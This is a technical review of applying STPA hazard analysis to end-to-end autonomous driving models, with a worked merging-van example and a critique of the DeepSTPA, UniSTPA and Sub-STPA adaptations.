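# Safety analysis inside end-to-end driving models: hazard analysis, internal monitoring and modular constraints

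## What is an end-to-end driving model, and what does STPA see from outside it?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a group of networks trained jointly, that turns sensor data into a driving plan. The plan may be a trajectory for the next few seconds or direct commands for steering, throttle and brakes. These models are displacing the older modular pipeline, in which separate programs handle perception (finding the road and other road users), prediction (forecasting how those road users will move), planning and control. Engineers can test each program in a pipeline on its own and can often identify which one caused a mistake on the road. An end-to-end model does not by default show which step went wrong, because most of what it computes between the camera and the plan is long lists of numbers with no agreed human meaning. Safety engineers have usually analysed the whole network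 as a single controller, looking only at the images that go in and the commands that come out.

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out, before any accident, how a system could cause harm and which conditions would prevent it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. It can explain a crash in which no part broke, so it suits software that can run exactly as built and still hit something. An analyst can apply STPA to an end-to-end model without knowing how the network works internally, and the result is useful but has definite limits.

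### Monolithic and modular models

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces image-based steering networks from ALVINN, which mapped road images to steering commands before the era of deep learning, to PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations to steer a car on real roads. If the image is the only input, there is no way to tell the car where to go, because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither. Later models therefore also took a route command as input.

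The pipeline's weakness was in how its programs fit together. Guan and colleagues describe perception programs tuned to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and planners that work from summaries missing much of what the sensors recorded. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors also accumulate from one program to the next. Joint training is meant to fix these problems. In its simplest form, the training procedure compares the model's plan with what a human driver did, then passes the error back through the network, adjusting every earlier stage to improve the plan.

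*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides current models into two kinds. A monolithic model is one network that runs from sensor to actuator and has no named parts. A modular end-to-end model has named parts, such as perception, prediction and planning, which are joined by explicit interfaces and trained together. A monolithic model also computes many intermediate results, but nobody has named them or trained them against labels. Guan and colleagues complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. They count a model as end-to-end when its learned structure serves the final driving objective, however much structure it has.

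### One camera frame through a modular model

UniAD and VAD, two research models from 2023, are the usual examples of modular end-to-end models. Suppose a car running such a model is in the right-hand lane of a highway, and its front camera photographs a van coming down a ramp.

The first stage turns the picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors, each summarising one patch of the image. These features are latent, so a person can't identify the van from them without a decoder. The next stage fills in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down layout of the area around the car with one feature vector per cell. To fill each cell, the model uses the known camera positions to compute where that patch of road would appear in the images, then takes features from those places. It also adds features from earlier frames, which carry information about motion. The van now takes up a few cells to the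 right of the car's lane.

The model picks out individual elements of the scene from this grid using tokens (also called queries), which are vectors trained to respond to road users or pieces of road. It compares each token with the grid and adds the best-matching features to it. After several rounds, each token represents one element. One agent token represents the van, and small decoding networks can read its class, position and speed from that token. Map tokens represent the lane divider and the edge of the road. UniAD tracks the van over time by carrying its agent tokens from frame to frame, while VAD stores the whole scene in vector form, with lane lines as chains of points.

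The agent tokens exchange information with one another and with the map tokens, and another decoder outputs several possible paths for the van, such as staying in the acceleration lane for a while or moving over at once, with a probability for each. UniAD also forecasts which cells of the grid will be occupied. A final token represents the car itself. It draws on what the other parts have computed and takes in the route command ("keep straight"), and a small network turns it into waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next three seconds. Evenly spaced waypoints mean steady speed, and waypoints that get closer together mean braking. A conventional controller converts the waypoints into brake pressure and steering angle.

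The boxes, lanes and forecast paths that an engineer sees on a screen are decoded from the tokens at intermediate stages. The tokens pass from stage to stage with whatever else the model learned to encode in them, and UniAD's planner also uses the BEV grid directly. A correct box is therefore weaker evidence about the plan than in a classical pipeline, where the planner receives little besides the box.

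### What manufacturers have put on the road

Commercial practice has moved toward end-to-end models, and the best-known product, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, looks closer to the monolithic kind. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12, released in 2024, as the first in which a single neural network handles everything from camera input to actuation, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Versions 13 and 14 extended this approach. Rivian has published a roadmap for end-to-end models trained on data from its own fleet, and NVIDIA presented a development platform with an open-source driving agent in early 2026. Several manufacturers plan to sell supervised end-to-end driving from 2026 onward, in which the car does nearly all of the driving while a human watches and stays ready to take over. The paper describes Waymo's system as fusing cameras,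 lidar and radar, but gives little indication of whether it uses one network or several.

"A single neural network" is a loose description, though, because UniAD is also one trainable network and it has named parts. Nebot and Berrio Perez's diagram of the end-to-end approach shows perception, mapping, prediction and planning as connected modules that learn jointly. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when the technical details were insufficient for a comparison. An outside analyst can inspect the tokens in UniAD or VAD, but only the manufacturer of a car on sale knows which parts its model has.

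### How STPA works

Safety engineers already had well-tried methods when STPA was introduced. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) records how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each intended function to find dangerous deviations.

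Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that many accidents involve no failed part. In their clearest example, the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, and the movement set off the sensitive touchdown sensors in them. The software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the ground. The sensors had behaved normally and the software had followed its requirements, but those requirements did not account for this false signal, which the engineers could have expected.

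*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a lander of this kind to explain the process model, a concept central to much of the method. The process model is a controller's internal picture of the thing it controls, and every controller, whether a program or a pilot, chooses its commands from one. STPA authors call the contents of this model "beliefs", even when they are values in a computer's memory. Feedback updates the process model, and the control algorithm, which is the controller's rule for choosing, turns it into a command. In the lander, the false touchdown signal set the process model to "on the ground", and the algorithm issued a command that would have been correct on the ground.

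STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders list the losses they will not accept, and the analyst derives the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas exclude anything that names a component from the list of hazards, including "brake failure", which is a cause. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard.

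The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers and controlled processes in which downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. The diagram shows functions rather than physical components, so two boxes may share a chip. An arrow means only that the information can be sent. In practice, a controller may not follow a command and a sensor may send no feedback.

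In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four types of unsafe control action (UCA): the controller may fail to give a command that is needed; give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, including too much or too little of it; give the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop a sustained command too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete. Each UCA must name the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to, and the context must be the true state of the world. For example, "brakes during a normal take-off" is a proper UCA, but "brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because the wrong belief is a cause and belongs to the fourth step. The analyst then inverts each UCA to get a constraint on the controller.

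The fourth step identifies causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, which explain how each UCA could occur. A controller may issue an unsafe command because it has physically failed, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller has sent it an unsafe input, or its process model is wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback was false, late or missing, because the designers never provided for that feedback, or because the controller misread correct feedback. A second group of scenarios covers commands that were right when the controller gave them but did not reach the brakes as intended. Practitioners seem to find this step the hardest. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

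Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and more. This claim calls for some caution, because they teach the method and cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as evidence. It is hard to dispute the narrower point that a method based on failures will have trouble with a controller that has not failed.

### A van merges and the car does not brake

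Suppose the car in the highway scene above is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The van comes off the ramp at 20 metres per second and moves into the car's lane 30 metres ahead. The end-to-end model keeps the car at its speed, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second and the car hits the van three seconds after the merge.

We can use the losses that Kou and colleagues listed for a highway driving function, which include injury to people, damage to the car and erosion of users' trust. They link all three to the hazard that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from other road users. We need to put a number on "safe" before we can test for this hazard. If the car closes on the van at a speed *v* and brakes at a steady rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*² / 2*a* to match the van's speed. With *v* at 10 metres per second and *a* at 3 metres per second squared, a firm but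 ordinary rate of braking, the distance is about 17 metres. The hazard can then be stated as follows.

**H:** The gap between the car and another vehicle in its lane is too short for the vehicle behind to match the other's speed by braking at 3 m/s².

The gap is 30 metres at the moment of the merge, and the car enters the hazardous state 1.3 seconds later. If it still hasn't braked two seconds after the merge, it would need to decelerate at 5 m/s², which is hard braking. After two and a half seconds it would need 10 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

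The control structure has a supervising driver at the top, who can brake or take over. Below the driver is the end-to-end model, treated as one unit with the small controller that follows its waypoints. This unit sends commands to the brakes, drive and steering, and receives camera images, the car's speed and the route. At the bottom is the controlled process, the car in traffic. Kou and colleagues draw the conventional STPA diagram of an end-to-end system in much the same way, with the entire model as one black-box controller.

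Going through the four types for the brake command gives this table.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The model does not command braking when a slower vehicle has merged ahead and the gap is closing [H] | It must command braking whenever a slower vehicle merges ahead and the gap would otherwise fall below the minimum |
| Provided | The model commands hard braking when the merged vehicle is pulling away and another car follows close behind [H] | It must not command hard braking when the gap ahead is growing and a vehicle is close behind |
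| Too late | The model commands braking only after the gap has fallen below the minimum [H] | It must command braking early enough to keep the gap above the minimum |
| Stopped too soon | The model releases the brake while the car is still faster than the vehicle ahead and the gap is near the minimum [H] | It must keep braking until the speeds match |

The first row is the case discussed here. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues analysed a highway pilot for a large manufacturer and listed a more general version of this case, in which the system fails to provide the longitudinal or lateral control action while avoiding objects on the highway.

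The analyst then looks for causes, and can trace some of them fully without opening the model. Dirt on the lens may hide the van, or a truck may block the view of the ramp. The command may be correct but the brake actuator slow. The supervising driver may assume that the car has detected the van, since nothing in the cabin shows otherwise, and so may not brake during the 1.3 seconds that matter. An engineer can address each of these causes with a change such as a lens washer, a second sensor, a faster actuator or a display.

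The difficult cases are those where the cameras show the van clearly and the brakes work. There are two basic scenarios.

*Scenario 1, wrong process model.* The van merges ahead and is plainly visible in the images. The model does not command braking because its process model wrongly predicts that the lane ahead will stay clear. The gap falls below the minimum [H].

*Scenario 2, inadequate control algorithm.* The van merges ahead, and the model correctly represents the van and its path. The model does not command braking because the rule it learned from driving data maintains speed in such a situation. The gap falls below the minimum [H].

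Neither scenario is finished, because both end with "the model misjudged the scene". In a comparable but finished scenario from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brake does not engage after landing because its controller registers the aircraft as already stopped. This happens because the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. That explanation identifies what to repair. For the van, the analyst has only a set of images and a set of waypoints, and both scenarios fit them equally well. The analyst therefore cannot tell from outside whether the fault lay in the process model or in the control algorithm, which the fourth step is supposed to keep apart.

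An analyst can learn a little more by replaying the merge in simulation with a darker van, a lower sun or a wider gap. These tests may show that the model fails only with pale vehicles against a bright sky, which would narrow the conditions under which the UCA occurs. They do not show what happened inside the model between the image and the plan.

### Whether to open the controller

One view is that the analysis has stopped where it should, because abstraction is part of STPA's design. Leveson and Thomas recommend a first pass at an abstract level even when the details are already known, since it gives quicker results and shows the broader issues, and they warn against system-level constraints that prescribe a particular solution. By that standard, "the model must command braking early enough to keep the gap above the minimum" is a complete and usable result. A test team can stage merges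 in simulation and on a track and count violations. The constraint applies equally to monolithic and modular models, and it still applies after retraining, when an analysis of the model's internals might have to start again. A separate device, such as an emergency brake with its own radar, can also enforce it.

According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers can study the parts of a system separately and combine the results only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. Joint training is hard to reconcile with the first two conditions. In a modular end-to-end model, it adapts the prediction part to the errors of that model's perception part, and the planner to the errors of both. A perception part that does well on its own test may therefore contribute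 to a bad plan, and one that does poorly may do no harm because the planner has learned to compensate. Analysing the parts one by one may bring back the approach that STPA was meant to replace.

On the other view, the causes engineers can fix lie inside the model. Kou and colleagues object that treating the model as a single black box hides the interactions among its parts and makes it hard to trace a hazard to biased data or a badly chosen training objective. The error with the van, for example, has several possible causes, and each suggests a different fix. If perception never formed a token for the van, engineers might add training images of vans in poor light. If a token formed but placed the van on the ramp when it was already in the lane, they might check the camera geometry. If perception was right but the forecast wrongly had the van waiting, they might add more recorded merges. If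 all of that was right and the planner kept its speed anyway, they might change what the training rewards. A team that knows only that the model misjudged the scene has to guess among these causes, and each guess may require a round of data collection and training.

Leveson and Thomas can also be cited in support of this second view, because they look inside their own controllers. In their aircraft example, they start with a wheel-braking subsystem, find a brake control unit within it, and divide that unit into an automatic-brake controller and a hydraulic controller, each with its own commands and feedback. They also deliberately leave one scenario unfinished, ending it with "Why?", and comment that no one can prevent inadequate feedback without understanding the reasons for it. They are discussing signals that reach a controller from outside, but the reasoning easily extends to an image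 that arrives intact and is mishandled somewhere between the image features and the plan. Yang and colleagues likewise split their highway pilot into strategic, tactical and operational controllers, and further divide the tactical one into inputs, models, decision-making and actions.

The two views serve different purposes, but the first overstates its case in treating a constraint on the whole controller as sufficient. In ordinary software, such a constraint becomes a requirement and a programmer writes code to meet it, but a trained network has no line of code where anyone could write "brake for merging vehicles". Engineers can test whether the network meets the constraint, which may be enough to decide whether to release a car. They can also add an external safeguard such as an emergency brake, but the brake has its own process model, which can be wrong about the van. Leveson and Thomas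 keep a UCA on the list even where a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too. To make the model itself meet the constraint, engineers have to change its data, training objective or architecture, and knowing only that "the model misjudged the scene" doesn't help them choose which to change.

When Leveson and Thomas analyse the inside of an aircraft's brake control unit, they rely on responsibilities that engineers assigned to its parts. The engineers decided that one part would engage the brakes on landing, worked out what information it would need, and provided a signal to supply it. In an end-to-end model, engineers choose the names of any separate parts and the labels for the read-outs, but training determines the rest. A monolithic model has no named parts to draw. A control structure of the inside of UniAD, with one box for perception and another for prediction,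 is therefore a hypothesis about what the network has learned, and an analyst who builds causal scenarios on it needs evidence that the parts do what their names suggest. Little of what passes between such parts is a command in the STPA sense, since perception only supplies information to the planner. STPA allows these information flows in a control structure, but its list of unsafe control actions does not apply to them directly.

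## How do DeepSTPA and UniSTPA carry STPA inside the model?

DeepSTPA and UniSTPA apply STPA inside the neural network by dividing it into components and looking for unsafe control actions among them. DeepSTPA comes from *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which covers any system that relies on machine learning and uses an automatic emergency brake as its example. Kou and colleagues published UniSTPA in 2025 for end-to-end driving models. Both methods also include the people who gather the data and train the network. STPA's concepts suit those people well, but they suit the inside of a running network less well, and much of what the two methods list there as control actions is better described as causes.

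### The gap that DeepSTPA set out to fill

Qi and colleagues first surveyed papers that combined STPA, or the accident theory behind it, with machine learning or autonomous robots. They found 144 by searching titles and abstracts, then removed duplicates and papers that covered one of the two subjects only in passing. The remaining 31 were published between 2015 and 2023, and road vehicles were their most common subject.

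In all 31 papers, the smallest unit in the control structure was a whole component, so a neural network was one box however many layers it had. Only two papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues accept that treating a component as one unit is detailed enough for ordinary software, because engineers know how they specified and built it, but not for a learned component, whose faults may come from its data, architecture or training.

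DeepSTPA keeps the usual steps of STPA and extends the control structure in two directions. Horizontally, it covers the development lifecycle from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, with developers as controllers. Vertically, it covers the inside of the network, with a separate box for each layer. Its control-action arrows may carry human commands, messages or plain data, whereas ordinary STPA reserves them for commands. Most of the difficulties with DeepSTPA result from this change.

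### An emergency brake with a deep Q-network

The brake in the example takes its decisions from a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error in simulation. After each action the simulator returns a reward, which is negative for something like a collision. From many such trials the network learns to estimate a Q-value for every action open to it: the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. In use, it picks the action with the highest estimate,

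*a* = argmax *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the situation as the system observes it and "argmax" means "the action that gives the largest value".

Qi and colleagues list three accidents to avoid: damage to the car, damage to things around it and injury to people. In their control structure, developers write the reward function and the simulation scenarios. They then choose the network's architecture, set how often it tries new actions during training, and configure the replay buffer, which stores past experiences for the network to learn from again. Finally, they test the result and install it in the car. In the installed component, observations pass through hidden layers to an output layer, which selects the braking signal.

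Five unsafe control actions illustrate the method.

| | Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The reward function is incomplete | Developers, before training |
| UCA-2 | A hyperparameter has the wrong value | Developers, during training |
| UCA-3 | The braking component does not give the correct signal | The whole component, on the road |
| UCA-4 | The kernel size or stride of a convolutional layer is too large | A layer inside the network |
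| UCA-5 | The estimated Q-value differs from the true maximum | The network's output |

A reward function is incomplete (UCA-1) if, for example, it penalises collisions but omits the brake's secondary goals. Hyperparameters (UCA-2) are settings that developers choose and training does not adjust. An analyst using ordinary STPA would find UCA-3 but not the two entries below it, which are meant to explain it. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the kernel, across its input and computes features at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops. Qi and colleagues reason that if the kernel or stride is too large, the layer extracts too little information from the scene.

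They carry only UCA-5 through to causes and requirements, so it is the best entry for judging the method. Suppose the car is closing on a stopped truck. The true value is −100 for not braking, because a collision follows, and −5 for braking hard. If the network estimates −2 for not braking and −5 for braking hard, it does not brake. But if it overestimates both values by 50, braking hard still ranks first and the car stops in time. An error in the estimated values is therefore dangerous only when it changes the order of the actions. UCA-5 omits this condition, although Leveson and Thomas require a UCA to state its context. Adding the context ("when a stopped vehicle lies ahead and only hard braking will avoid it") turns UCA-5 into UCA-3 plus a reason for the unsafe action.

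The analysis then pairs four causes of UCA-5 with four remedies.

| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The network copes poorly with situations outside its training | Vary and enlarge the training data artificially |
| Trying new actions conflicts with using the best known ones | Balance the two, for example by acting at random a small share of the time |
| The network needs too many examples to learn well | Let it learn again from stored experiences |
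| Rewards come too rarely to guide learning | Add intermediate rewards |

These requirements are sound advice for training any deep Q-network, but none of them mentions vehicles, distances or braking. The third is already met, since the replay buffer appears in the control structure that Qi and colleagues drew. They say that a fuller list of causes would need specialists in this kind of learning. Even so, STPA's main strength is that it traces each requirement back to a specific hazard, and that link is very weak here, because a developer could meet all four requirements and still have a system that fails to brake for stopped trucks.

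Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with STPA on six attributes. They judge that STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". DeepSTPA adds the learned model to the hardware and software causes that STPA covers, and it extends the analysis from operation to development. They rate both its cost and its difficulty as high, and STPA's as low. These ratings come from DeepSTPA's own inventors, and the STPA results came from an earlier study of a generic emergency brake rather than a new analysis of the learned one. Qi and colleagues call the outcome unsurprising because a larger control structure yields more control actions and so more UCAs, which is true of any larger diagram. Showing that the extra entries are worth the extra effort would require giving two teams the same network with known faults, assigning each team one method, and comparing how many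 of the faults they find.

### UniSTPA on a highway pilot

Kou and colleagues apply UniSTPA to a Level 3 highway function, in which the car drives itself and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Their method has five steps because they count writing requirements as a separate step.

DeepSTPA and UniSTPA first define losses and hazards. The four losses are injury, damage to the car, lost trust, and traffic violations or disruption. The six hazards are that the car leaves its correct lane position, comes too close to other road users, follows an unreasonable trajectory, operates outside the conditions it was designed for, responds wrongly to traffic signals, or fails to hand over safely when the system degrades. They then link each hazard to the losses it can cause.

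The second step is to define the control structure, which spans five stages of the model's life. The third is to search the stages and modules for unsafe control actions, 14 of which are presented as representative.

| Stage | Main contents | UCAs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Choice of roads, traffic and lighting to cover | 2 | The scenarios leave out complex weaving at ramp merges |
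| Data preparation | Sensors, map and data fusion | 3 | Conflicting sensor data stay unresolved at high speed |
| Closed-loop training | Perception, navigation, prediction and planning, and a simulated environment | 4 | Training favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | Evaluation and checking of trajectories | 2 | The validator misses conflicts in dense traffic |
| Deployment | The model in the car, with actuators and driver | 3 | The driver gets no prompt to take over at the system's limits |

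Two of these examples, scenarios that leave out weaving at merges and training that favours fast cruising, could explain why the car didn't brake for the merging van. An analysis of the finished car could list both as causes, but UniSTPA assigns each to a stage of development at which someone could have prevented it.

The fourth step identifies causes, and the fifth turns them into requirements. For example, the third UCA in the training stage, UCA-LT3, is "Inaccurate prediction of other vehicles' lane-change intentions", which Kou and colleagues link to unsafe distance and unreasonable trajectories. In the van's case, the inaccurate prediction is that the van will stay on the ramp.

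| Possible cause of the wrong forecast | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| The training data contain too few complex lane changes | Add such lane changes, recorded or artificially varied |
| The model is too simple to pick up the early signs of a lane change | Add temporal attention, which lets the model weigh earlier frames |
| Information passes between modules too slowly, so forecasts are out of date | Share features between modules with little delay |
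| The loss function, which scores errors during training, gives lane changes too little weight | Redesign the loss function to raise their weight |

The analyst now has four candidate explanations instead of "the model misjudged the scene", and each suggests something to check, such as the number of lane changes in the data, the delay between modules, or how the loss function weighs a missed merge. This is an improvement, although an experienced engineer might have written the same list without STPA. But the analysis doesn't provide a way to find out which cause applies to a particular network. Its requirements also contain no numbers, so a team could nominally meet two of them by adding some lane changes to its data and a temporal attention layer to its model, even if the forecasts didn't improve.

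The entry is also inconsistent. Its control action is the training of the prediction and planning module, but its description is a wrong forecast by that module. Its type is "mistimed", although an inaccurate forecast is not the same as a late one. The only listed cause that could make the forecast late is slow transmission between modules, which happens in the running car, not during training.

A stricter version would make the development team the controller:

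*The development team stops training the prediction module while it still fails to forecast late merges [unsafe distance].*

This is an ordinary UCA of the type "stopped too soon". The team decides when to stop, its feedback is the test scores, and its process model is its belief about how good the network is. In one causal scenario, the team took its test recordings from the same drives as its training recordings, so neither set contains many late merges. The scores look good, and the team wrongly believes that the module is ready. The constraint is that the team must not stop until the error on a separate set of late merges is below a stated limit, which a reviewer can check.

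### How deep UniSTPA goes

The smallest units in UniSTPA's control structure are the functional modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Kou and colleagues describe their analysis as going "within the model's internal layers", but they do not analyse the layers of these modules or the features and tokens that pass between them. In this respect UniSTPA is shallower than DeepSTPA. Kou and colleagues also state that it covers only modular end-to-end models.

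The modules also appear only in the training stage. At deployment, the end-to-end model is again a single controller that sends commands to the brakes and steering, as in conventional STPA. The three UCAs for that stage are safety thresholds that are too lenient, an emergency command that the car carries out too late, and a missing takeover prompt. None covers what one part of the running network passes to another. When the van merges and the car holds its speed, UniSTPA therefore gives the analyst causes to look for in the training history and some runtime monitors that Kou and colleagues propose for the modules, but no control structure of the running network.

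According to Kou and colleagues, an analyst who applied traditional STPA to the system in operation would have missed most of the 14 UCAs. Eleven of them belong to stages before deployment, so the analyst would miss them by limiting the analysis to operation, which STPA does not require. Leveson (2003) had already applied the method to the organisational and social side of a public water system, and had used it to guide a design, not just to check a finished one. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas recommends starting before the main design decisions. Kou and colleagues nonetheless rate STPA as a method for "later phases". They also rate its cost as high, while Qi and colleagues rate it as low, which suggests that such ratings are not very reliable.

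UniSTPA's claim to be first also needs correcting. Kou and colleagues write that all current methods treat deep learning models as black boxes, but they cite Qi and colleagues, who analysed single layers in 2023. UniSTPA's narrower contribution is to apply the lifecycle idea to modular end-to-end driving and work out a fuller example. Kou and colleagues say that the case study validates the method's effectiveness, but it shows only that an analyst can carry out the steps and produce plausible entries. They did not train a model to the requirements, have a second team repeat the analysis, or measure whether any car drove more safely.

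### Whether an internal signal is a control action

Both methods assume that an unsafe control action still makes sense as a concept inside a network. Leveson and Thomas define control by purpose and authority. A controller makes decisions to reach a goal, and it typically supervises what is below it and intervenes when necessary. Producing a response is not enough to make something a control action. In their example, a high temperature reading can lead a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is feedback.

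By this definition, the kernel size in UCA-4 is neither a control action nor a signal. Developers fix it before training and it is the same for every frame, so it can never be missing or late. Choosing the kernel size is a control action by the developers, but DeepSTPA already covers that under UCA-2, since kernel size is a hyperparameter. The effect of a bad choice on the road is a causal scenario for UCA-3. It is also doubtful that a larger kernel generally extracts less information, because a wider window covers more of the scene at each position. Qi and colleagues did not train networks with different kernel sizes to test this.

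UCA-5 also belongs among the causes. The Q-values are the network's estimates of what each action will lead to, and its decision rule is to pick the action with the highest value. A wrong Q-value is therefore close to a process model flaw in STPA.

The link from perception to planning is a more serious candidate, because perception passes its output to the planner in every frame. But perception sets no goal for the planner, does not check what the planner did and cannot overrule it, so its role is like that of the temperature sensor. The planner's waypoints, however, are a command in the full sense, because the small controller that follows them exists to carry them out and the car's measured motion shows whether it has. The training program is arguably a controller too, since its goal is to reduce the error, it acts on the network's weights, and it gets the new error back as feedback.

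Leveson and Thomas themselves provide the best defence of the two methods. They say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, the search for UCAs will pass over it, but the next step asks what happens when feedback is missing or late and arrives at the same scenarios. The reasoning should work in the other direction as well. We can test it by putting STPA's four questions to the token that represents the van in a model such as UniAD:

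- The perception part never forms a token for the van.
- It forms one, but the token places the van on the ramp when it is already in the lane.
- The token appears a second after the van has moved over.
- The perception part drops the token while the van is still ahead, perhaps because spray hides it for a moment.

Each of these could explain why the car did not brake. The list is the same whether the analyst classifies the items as unsafe control actions of perception or as causes of the planner's failure to brake.

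Other analysts have departed from standard STPA in similar ways. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) counts unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands as UCAs. In a glossary on STPA for software, the Eclipse Foundation notes that it can be useful to include elements that are neither controllers nor controlled processes. At an ELISA Project (2022) workshop on Linux in safety applications, Huawei engineers presented an STPA of dynamic memory allocation, where the controlled process is not physical.

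The defence holds for signals whose content somebody can state, such as the van's position. It doesn't help with UCA-4, because a kernel size is not a signal. It is also hard to apply to the latent features that accompany the token, because an analyst can't call a signal wrong without knowing what the right one would have been, and for most latent features nobody knows. Moreover, an internal signal can lead to a hazard only if the planner uses it, and checking whether it does requires experiments on the trained network.

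The label also somewhat affects how thorough the search is. The four types suit commands, but nearly everything that can go wrong with a description of a traffic scene falls under "provided, but wrong", which gives the analyst little help in finding specific errors. Qi and colleagues seem to have noticed this, because they divide that type into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". These resemble the guide words of HAZOP, which *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts to machine learning.

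It seems best to reserve "unsafe control action" for the model's commands to the car and developers' decisions, and to treat internal signals as causal scenarios in the fourth step. This would lose nothing useful from DeepSTPA or UniSTPA. Entries such as UCA-4 would move to the list of causes, where an analyst has to say which unsafe command each one explains and in what situation.

### What analysis at several levels costs

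There is no record of how many hours either method took, but the UniSTPA case gives some idea of how the work grows. Kou and colleagues derive 20 causal scenarios and 17 requirements from six of their 14 UCAs. At the same rate, all 14 would produce about 47 scenarios, and Kou and colleagues selected those 14 from a larger set because space was limited. They leave tools that would automate the analysis, and so reduce its complexity and cost, to future work.

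The best evidence on multi-level STPA in the car industry comes from *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023). Car makers buy many subsystems from suppliers, who may buy parts from other suppliers. In the handbook, analysts add detail by replacing each abstract box with the boxes inside it, which eventually produces one large diagram that exposes every part. Nouri and colleagues suspected that this would not work across company boundaries. Between January and March 2023, they interviewed 14 safety experts in Sweden for one to two hours each. The experts averaged 15 years in the industry and 12 in safety.

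Twelve of the 14 participants said that car makers and suppliers are not fully transparent with each other about technical details. Twelve also said that a subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the vehicle function, which it needs to work out the hazards. Eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. One participant thought that the openness STPA assumes would be possible only in open-source projects.

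Nouri and colleagues propose an adaptation called Sub-STPA. The car maker analyses the vehicle as a whole and derives safety requirements for each subsystem. The supplier starts from these requirements instead of searching for losses and hazards. In its control structure, the supplier includes only its own subsystem and combines everything outside it into a single controlled process that provides the inputs and receives the outputs. The supplier then searches for UCAs and their causes as usual, and can trace each result back to a hazard of the vehicle.

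Nouri and colleagues use the example of a camera system that detects objects. The full STPA diagram has eight elements and the Sub-STPA diagram has two, from which they conclude that the full analysis takes about four times the effort and cost. This estimate is based only on the number of elements. Two elements may take longer to analyse than eight if they are harder to understand, and the car maker still has to analyse the rest. There is better evidence that experts prefer Sub-STPA. Nouri and colleagues showed the 14 experts both methods on this example without saying which was the original, and 11 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. None of them had used it on a real project.

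In the camera example, the subsystem takes in light from the scene and sends object information and predictions to the "controlled process". Sub-STPA therefore treats a description of the scene as a control action, as UniSTPA does when it assigns UCAs to perception. Most of the experts apparently saw no obstacle in this, although the interviews did not ask about it directly.

If one company trains an entire end-to-end model, secrecy between suppliers matters less, and an analyst can in principle inspect every part. But the analysis becomes harder to keep up to date. When analysts treat the levels of a system separately, a new camera system requires only a new analysis of that system and a check of its connections. Joint training removes that advantage, because analysts may need to re-examine every part after each round, including the parts nobody meant to change.

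Some guidance advises against using STPA at these depths. Nouri and colleagues report that SAE J3187, the recommended practice for STPA in the car industry, favors fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis for subsystems. They also cite an earlier study which found that STPA is most useful at the vehicle level and loses some of its advantage below that. Nouri and colleagues object that changing methods between levels breaks the trace from a vehicle hazard to a software requirement, and that complex driving systems can have more than five levels to connect. The objection has some merit, but a fault tree can begin from an unsafe control action, which then links the two methods.

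### Adaptations since 2025

No independent team appears to have published an application of DeepSTPA or UniSTPA to a trained driving model. STPA itself is still actively used for automated driving, and people continue to modify it. In *STAMP-WA*, Okada and Gallina (2026) note that using STPA in the car industry "has been considered challenging" and offer another adaptation. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* addresses ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault, and points out that STPA gives no guidance on specifying the driving scenarios the standard requires.

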